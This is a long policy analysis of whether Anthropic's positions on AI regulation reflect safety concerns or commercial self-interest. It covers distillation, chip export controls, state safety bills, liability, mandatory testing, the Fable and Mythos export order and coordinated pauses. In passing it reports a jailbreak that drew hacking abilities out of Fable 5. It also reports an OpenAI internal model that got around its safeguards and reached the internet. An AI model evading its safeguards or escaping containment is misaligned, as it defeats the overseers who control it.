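Critics answer that distillation is a normal part of building AI. The July letter called it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate uses with misappropriation. Critics also think Anthropic is badly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya found it hard to understand why companies accused of taking other people's work without permission should object when others take theirs.

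The inconsistency is real, but it does not show that distillation is harmless. If a lab spends billions training a model and a competitor can cheaply copy much of the model's ability, the lab has less reason to spend the money, and chip controls hold the competitor back less. Both Anthropic's shareholders and someone who fears a Chinese military lead therefore have a reason to want distillation stopped.

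Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with improper distillation. They differ mostly about how much distillation is improper. Existing law may not help much. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but it argues for government action because the operations use large numbers of fake accounts, which it often identifies only after they have collected a great deal of data.

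### Who would pay for the remedies

Amodei did not say exactly what he wanted the government to do about distillation, and the possible measures differ greatly in severity. A duty to report attacks would mean a little paperwork for labs. Amodei's June 2026 policy framework would give frontier developers a channel for reporting attacks to a government agency. The administration was considering a far more severe measure, sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation.

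If the US government put Moonshot on the Entity List for distilling Claude, American companies could find it difficult or impossible to use Kimi lawfully. That would have almost the same effect as a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on three or four labs could remove most of the Chinese competition from the American market without being called a ban. Advocates of open models told Axios that they feared restrictions of this kind, including on models whose developers had copied nobody. Amodei's rejection of a ban means much less if he would accept sanctions this broad, and his statement doesn't rule them out.

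The table shows where the costs of the main options would probably fall. The entries are judgements, because most of these measures are only proposals or drafts.

| Measure | Who pays | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models (Amodei opposes it) | Chinese labs and the American companies that build on their models | Gains some customers |
| No chips or chipmaking equipment for China | Chinese labs, Nvidia, AMD and makers of the equipment | Faces weaker competitors and may get chips more easily |
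| No rented computing power for Chinese labs | Chinese labs, data centres in South-East Asia and Nvidia | As above |
| Sanctions on labs caught distilling | Those labs and American companies that use their models | Keeps more of its lead, and gains customers if the models disappear |
| Stricter checks on customers, to catch distillation | Closed labs and their honest customers | Pays for the checks and may lose a few sales |
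| Safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Every frontier lab, with open developers least able to limit misuse after release | Pays for tests and accepts delay |

November's events gave some idea of how much the chip measures affect competitors. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who called the combination of new chip rules and American efforts against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. The founder of a research company expected acute pressure on companies training large models. However, businesses that only use AI in their products had hardly noticed, and Alibaba was already training its next models on chips it had designed itself. This makes Huang's warning about a protected Chinese chip industry look more plausible.

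Businesses that lost access to Kimi would not all switch to Claude. Mishcon de Reya points out that for simpler work, companies may soon find that owning the hardware and running an open model is cheaper than paying a closed lab for every use. This makes a ban less valuable to Anthropic than it would be if all of Kimi's users moved to Claude.

Small open developers also worry about testing. Anthropic's proposal would exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but adds that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. A threshold just below Kimi K3's capability would affect very few start-ups, but a much lower one could remove many of the free models that compete with Claude on price.

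### How the rival accounts read the episode

Amodei publicly opposed the ban, the measure that would have most openly protected his company, which counts against the claim that Anthropic wants every rule that hurts its competitors. But he gave up little by opposing it. The administration had already abandoned several versions, the ban might have brought Anthropic few new customers, and dozens of companies were angry about the idea. A calculating executive could have disowned the ban and kept asking for chip controls, which have support in both parties and weaken the same competitors before they can train their next model.

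Amodei's three requests are about what one would expect if beliefs about danger explain his views. But the fit is limited evidence for that explanation, because he gave the reasons and the policies in the same statement.

The timing of the three requests is better evidence. Amodei had asked Congress for tests and a secure chip supply chain by 2023, years before a Chinese lab threatened Anthropic's sales. The campaign against distillation looks more recent. In July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had consistently advocated all three measures, but an essay he wrote that year gave only transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs as examples of its earlier advocacy. Distillation may have become a priority because it helped China catch up, because it helped competitors undercut Claude, or both. Financial interest is more likely to have shaped the request on distillation than the other two.

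Google and OpenAI signed a letter against new restrictions and belonged to a trade group that opposed the chip bills. This is some evidence that labs mostly want no regulation, but it does not explain why Anthropic broke with them both times. Executives also made these decisions, which may not reflect what shareholders want. For example, a donor with Anthropic shares could easily fund a campaign for a ban on Kimi that Amodei would oppose.

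On 30 November 2026 Amodei included the measures against China in a larger plan for federal law. He asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and act more firmly against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The plan would also let the government block models, including Anthropic's, and slow their development. As in 2023, he argued that tighter export controls would give American companies room to be more careful.

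If Congress passed the whole plan, it would burden Anthropic far more than chip controls alone, but the chip controls have more support than the rest. The Republican Speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, while Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that some safety experts and progressive politicians thought the proposals were too weak. Congress could therefore restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors without restricting Anthropic, even if Amodei sincerely wanted both.

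## Testing, liability and government power over a firm's own models

Chip controls burden Anthropic little, so its support for them doesn't show what regulation it would accept for itself. Its positions on bills that would regulate its own models are better evidence, and American states have debated several such bills since 2024. As with chip controls, a company's position is not necessarily its shareholders'.

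### SB 1047 and whether to wait for harm

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to set up a safety programme before training a model and to assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process.

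Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in July that it would not support the bill without amendments. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, which means penalising a company for poor precautions before any harm has occurred. Under the bill, California could have sued a developer whose safety plan did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would decide what its plan contained, and the state could act before harm occurred only if the company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

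In exchange, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability after a catastrophe if weaknesses in its plan had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer owes the public more care than a laptop maker does, because it can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product.

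Anthropic's other requests included:

- abolishing the Frontier Model Division;
- 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours;
- no new identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing, because federal rules already required them;
- secure storage of a dangerous model's weights, instead of deletion, as a legal remedy;
- an exemption for companies that adapt someone else's model, unless they spend more than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater.

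The last request would mainly have helped smaller companies, and the others would have helped every large lab, so Anthropic was trying to make the bill cheaper to comply with rather than to burden its competitors. Its public-interest reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also warned that an agency with vague powers might follow a "political agenda".

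But waiting for harm also suits shareholders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $500 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would want the lab to spend the money. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $200 million, and a purely selfish board would not spend $500 million to avoid it. A state that can order precautions in advance can make the lab spend the money, and Anthropic wanted to narrow that power. Liability also can only compensate the victims of the first catastrophe, although Anthropic's exception for imminent risks partly answers this objection.

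The legislature adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it now believed, without being certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It thought companies like itself could manage the bill's burden. It still disliked the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

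The same letter is unusually good evidence of why Anthropic later asked for more regulation. In it, Anthropic predicted that detailed rules like those in aerospace could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once people knew more about what worked. Amodei called for an aviation-style regulator 22 months later. He may also have had commercial reasons, but he was following a timetable Anthropic had published when it was a much smaller company.

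OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, and suggested no amendments. It argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with national security risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. It supported federal bills to back a government AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these bills would have required developers to do anything. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal law, but in 2024 that meant having no binding rules.

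### The three laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a year later California passed SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the new bill a "watered-down successor" to SB 1047, whose most controversial provision had been liability for catastrophes. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, shortly before it passed. The company said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington acted. SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested the year before.

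New York's legislature went further in its RAISE Act by requiring outside audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators then removed the audits after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul at one point proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's wording. Anthropic's *Policy* page lists RAISE among the laws the company advocated, but does not distinguish between the version with audits, which were the expensive part, and the version without them.

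Illinois restored them in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says the law follows the same core template as the California and New York laws.

All three laws cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York set its casualty threshold at 100.

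Illinois added a requirement that, from 2028, an independent auditor check every year whether a company has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

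| Bill | Outside audit | Deadline to report a serious incident | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours in the July 2024 text | Asked for amendments, then thought the benefits probably exceeded the costs | Opposed it |
| SB 53, California | No | 15 days | Endorsed it | Said after it passed that it could "live with it" |
| RAISE Act, New York | Dropped in negotiations | 72 hours | Supported it | Says it worked with lawmakers on it |
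| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |

In 2026, Anthropic supported a 72-hour deadline, which it had called counterproductive in 2024, and audits that its main trade-association critics still opposed. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Anthropic had raised a similar worry about the audits in SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network also opposed SB 315.

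This is real movement towards rules that bind the labs themselves, but the cost to them is small. Anthropic's annual revenue had reached about $65 billion by August 2026, so the maximum $3 million penalty equals about 24 minutes of its sales. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* judged the bill not particularly burdensome and took the two labs' endorsements as a sign that they expected to comply easily. The auditor checks a company against its own plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous.

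The labs may also have supported SB 315 to avoid a set of differing state laws. Without a federal law, a company could face many of these, and complying with a third law on the same template costs much less than complying with one that has new definitions and deadlines. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that aligned state laws could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". A lab with no interest in safety could have supported SB 315 to avoid the extra compliance costs.

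### Who pays after a catastrophe

Illinois was also considering a bill, SB 3444, that would have protected large AI companies from lawsuits over specified harms. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2026. The liability shield covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed at least $1 billion of property, according to PPC Land (2026). The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

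A developer qualified only if it published a safety plan and a report on the model before releasing it, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also count as compliant by accepting the EU's safety requirements for powerful models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and testing.

Under SB 3444, a developer's liability would have depended mainly on whether it had acted "recklessly". A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take the care that a sensible company would. In incidents with 100 or more casualties, victims who could prove only negligence would have recovered nothing from the developer, though a careless developer could still have been sued over 99 injuries. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*,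 that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually have to pay damages regardless of their state of mind.

OpenAI backed the bill. Niedermeyer testified for it, and a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

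The shield would have been worth money to both companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing a $200 billion negligence case. The shield would then be worth $200 million a year to each, and neither would take customers from the other. Anthropic gave up this benefit for itself as well as for OpenAI, which is hard to explain as an attack on a competitor. But Wisor thought the bill had a slim chance of passing. If that chance was 5%, Anthropic gave up at most an expected $10 million a year. In return, it looked more responsible than OpenAI shortly before both companies hoped to go public.

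In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer obtained written testimony, reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, apparently the first time it had supported outside audits in a state bill. Dougherty separately confirms that OpenAI supported SB 315 before it passed, so the reports of a reversal are sound.

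OpenAI's explanation is less convincing. Niedermeyer said the company had supported other parts of SB 3444 and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. But the shield was the bill's central provision, and Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI also gave up little by disowning the shield, since Cunningham had already written in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

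Opposing a liability shield only preserves existing law. The labs have shown much less interest in supporting stricter liability, which would expose them to lawsuits that victims cannot win today. Anthropic came closest in 2026, when it supported SB 3261, which later became SB 315. Munis reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Levi and colleagues mention no such provision in the enacted law, which only the attorney general can enforce.

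Even that support may have carried little risk for Anthropic. It does not offer its consumer product to people under 18, although other companies can build products for children on its models under extra conditions. A competitor with millions of teenage users would face far more claims. Liability for harm to children could therefore bind Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself, even though the bill treated every large developer alike.

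The strongest offer on catastrophes remains the shared liability that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It was still based on fault, because a developer whose plan met the best standards of the time would not have had to pay. Strict liability, which American law applies to oil spills and nuclear accidents, makes a company pay however careful it was. Anthropic also offered its version in return for weaker enforcement before harm occurred. A month later, it listed stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators and insurance rules among several possible incentives.

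Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. Neither Munis nor PPC Land reports that any lab supports the bills, and Amodei's June 2026 proposals did not include liability. The companies' record fits financial self-interest best on this issue, because a rich company with many customers has more to lose from liability than from the other rules. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe also has a reason to put testing first, since a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic. But that does not explain leaving liability out altogether, because Anthropic argued in 2024 that the threat of liability would make companies more careful.

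### Tests that could stop a release

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios reported that OpenAI's version did not go as far:

| Provision | Version Anthropic endorsed | Version OpenAI endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months | Yes | Apparently not |
| Public reports on the findings | Yes | Apparently not |
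| Attorney general can sue for non-compliance and seek civil penalties | Yes | No |

Two entries are uncertain because Axios lists all three provisions and then says that OpenAI's bill "does not have that", which may not refer to all three. The six-monthly tests are the important difference, because they would have checked whether a model was dangerous, while the Illinois audits check whether a company kept its promises. OpenAI's choice suggests that its endorsement of SB 315 a few months earlier did not mean it would support the strictest bill. Anthropic had less to fear from the tests, since it already submits its models to the American and British governments' testing bodies before release.

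Amodei had asked for tests with more serious consequences in June. In his proposal, models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four areas and protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

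These proposals went much further than federal policy. President Trump had signed an order that set up only voluntary evaluations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei would face new accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

Whether that accusation is fair depends partly on the threshold, which Amodei did not specify. If Congress used the 10^26 operations in the state laws, the tests would probably apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, the five companies that PPC Land, citing Wired, expected SB 3444 to cover. Start-ups would not have to run them. The EU's threshold for the most powerful models is ten times lower and would cover more developers.

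Any fixed threshold will also cover more companies over time. A developer whose largest model used a fifth of 10^26 operations will cross a 10^26 threshold in about 18 months if it triples its training compute every year, the rate Anthropic has quoted for Chinese labs. At the fivefold rate quoted for American labs, it will take a year. In 2024 Anthropic wanted California to be able to raise the threshold in SB 1047, which would have kept smaller developers exempt for longer. A lab trying to burden its challengers with compliance work would have wanted the threshold to stay fixed.

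A compute threshold could even put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A competitor that distilled Claude might copy some of its most dangerous abilities and still use too little computing power to be tested. This may be one reason that Amodei, in his July statement on open-weight models, asked for tests of all "sufficiently capable" models without mentioning compute.

The rest of the proposal is riskier for open-weight developers than for closed labs, because open-weight developers cannot withdraw a model that fails a later test. If Congress wrote the duty to protect model weights into law without an exception for open-weight models, publishing weights might be illegal. In July, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models, so he presumably did not intend this. Meta would still have the most reason to object among the five large companies.

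### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to order Anthropic to stop providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

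Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told it that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, which has powerful hacking abilities, and its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from using those abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked in only one case. It believed the same technique could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had taken no action against.

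The timing was bad for shareholders because Anthropic had confidentially filed for its public offering earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst's warning that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Some might move to open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely. But the immediate loss was smaller than it looked, because both models were expensive to run and Anthropic had planned to include them in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. The share offering went ahead in November at a much higher valuation, though nobody can say what the price would have been without the ban.

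Critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. It had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release and had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that when a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Anthropic answered that it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order came without a technical explanation and singled out one company for a weakness that others shared. Anthropic had raised similar concerns before. Amodei's proposal had asked for outside assessment and protection against favouritism, and in 2024 the company had warned about officials with a political agenda.

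The June order also came from an administration that was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

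Some of Anthropic's objections would apply even to a fair process, because they concern how safe a model has to be. The company said that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every lab from releasing new models. Amodei's proposal would block models with "unacceptable" risks but does not specify how large a risk that is. If the standard is so loose that Anthropic's models always pass, the power to block them barely constrains the company. A regulator may also need to withdraw a dangerous model before it can publish a full explanation, just as an aviation regulator may need to ground an aircraft before investigators have finished.

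Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). His resistance is consistent with wanting to protect revenue, but also with believing the flaw was trivial, and outsiders cannot easily judge how serious it was. Ball speculated that some of Anthropic's safety-minded employees might welcome the order because it could slow AI development, but he offered no evidence of what they thought.

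The government first eased the restrictions in late June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls was dated 30 June, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

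Anthropic announced that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to the government's security priorities. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove does not say which of these promises, if any, the government required. It is also unclear what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private during those two weeks, and the company's lobbying reports will not be enough to establish this.

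Anthropic publicly maintained its position. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests again in July, and his November plan for federal law would still let the government block Anthropic's models. If he had supported that power only because he never expected it to be used against his own company, he had good reason to stop supporting it after June.

The June order also made a statute more attractive to shareholders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory tests would cost Anthropic $1 billion a year in fees and delays, and that sudden government orders would cost it an average of $3 billion a year. A law that replaced the orders with tests would save it $2 billion a year. So by July 2026 a selfish company could have wanted Amodei's law, even though it would have opposed the same law when the alternative was no government control. But this cannot explain why Amodei suggested mandatory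 tests to Congress in 2023, when Anthropic had no such orders to fear.

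## Pauses and agreed slowdowns

A pause costs a lab more than any other rule, so it should be the measure lab shareholders are most likely to resist. But by the end of November 2026, the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, and both companies had held back some of their own training. How much this counts against the hypothesis depends largely on who else would have to slow down.

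### Who pays for a pause

Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On those figures, a lab that paused alone for six months could fall from first place to last among its American competitors. If every American lab paused for six months, none would lose ground to another, but all would lose at least half their lead over China.

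| Who pauses | Which competitors gain | What shareholders of a leading US lab lose |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | Its American rivals first, then Chinese labs | Future growth, customers and the lab's place in the race |
| Every leading American lab | Chinese labs, and any developer the pause does not cover | Future growth and part of the lead over China |
| Every leading lab, including China's | Almost none, if nobody cheats | Future growth, but not the lab's place in the race |

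In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that shareholders give up much less by supporting a joint slowdown than by supporting a slowdown by their own firm alone.

How much a lab loses from a pause also depends on what triggers it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, hire one auditor whose finding against any model stops them all, or pause because the law requires it. With a shared auditor, a careless lab's failure would also stop careful labs, so the careless lab would not fall behind them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing all American labs without stopping any, by requiring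 each to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and publish the results.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Until February 2026, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

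Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

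The hypothesis predicts this change. Anthropic gave up its strictest rule for itself as its models grew more capable and the rule became more likely to put it at a disadvantage. But someone who sincerely believed that the least careful lab would take the lead could have made the same decision.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had helped to invent such policies in 2023. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explained that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by declaring it unsafe to train a more capable model without them. Many outsiders had understood the policy as a firm promise. One commenter on the post recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always called it an explicit commitment and had told him to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he had found consistent, but another reader disagreed,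 citing Karnofsky's earlier writing in favour of if-then commitments.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

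The letter is not binding. Its signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but disagreed about whether to use it. Mowshowitz collected their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought labs had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that phrases such as "may need" were there to attract signatures.

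The signatures are still useful because they show how support varied between companies. One count used staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI lab, DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were the most willing to sign, although they should have been the least willing if equity made people reluctant to slow AI down. Much of their wealth is in a company that sells little except AI, whereas Google's share price also depends on advertising and other businesses. However, Anthropic tends to hire people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed, so signing carried little risk to anyone's career. More than nine in ten of its employees did not sign, perhaps because they disagreed, were indifferent or were too busy.

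### From September's essay to November's delay

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting outsiders check a company's work is not the same as slowing down, and that every real slowdown in the plan depended on parties other than Anthropic.

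Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Altman replied two days later that labs could start without an exemption. But OpenAI had itself been asking lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would be illegal, according to a Wired report cited in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Anthropic's legal concern therefore had some basis.

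The American and Chinese governments mattered most, and neither was interested in a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

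Both companies have since held back some work without waiting for others. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company acting only in its own interest might also have paused, since another such incident could have harmed it far more than losing a few weeks of training.

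Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

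| Measure | Whom it binds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | None |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Lasts until January, or longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic | An experiment, with safety and security research exempt |
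| The same wait, lasting 60 to 90 days | Every lab at or near the frontier | Congress has to pass a law |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, proposed by OpenAI | Every frontier lab | The industry has to agree on standards |

The most detailed criticism, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that no outsider saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the risk section of its prospectus. It also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not affect what it was selling at the time. But *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

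The share price does not show whether the delay was costly. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The competitive risk was real, as Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

The 14-day wait sets research back less than it appears to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses about a day and a half of work, and a 90-day wait loses nine days. If it would double their speed, a 90-day wait loses 90 days of work at the old pace. The rule therefore slows research a lot only when AI is greatly speeding up its own development, which is the situation Amodei fears.

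This also weakens the charge that he designed his proposed law to protect incumbents. Large labs can more easily afford evaluators and mandatory tests, but the lab whose new model is most useful for research loses the most from the waiting period.

Anthropic's private lobbying was less ambitious. In October it was promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Tech Trenches, the text leaked, and a member of Anthropic's policy team said the company would revise the part about state law. By November Amodei wanted to keep existing liability law in force and leave states free to go further in most areas. The draft is stronger evidence of what Anthropic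 was prepared to accept than an essay with no bill attached, although the company may have thought only a narrow bill could pass.

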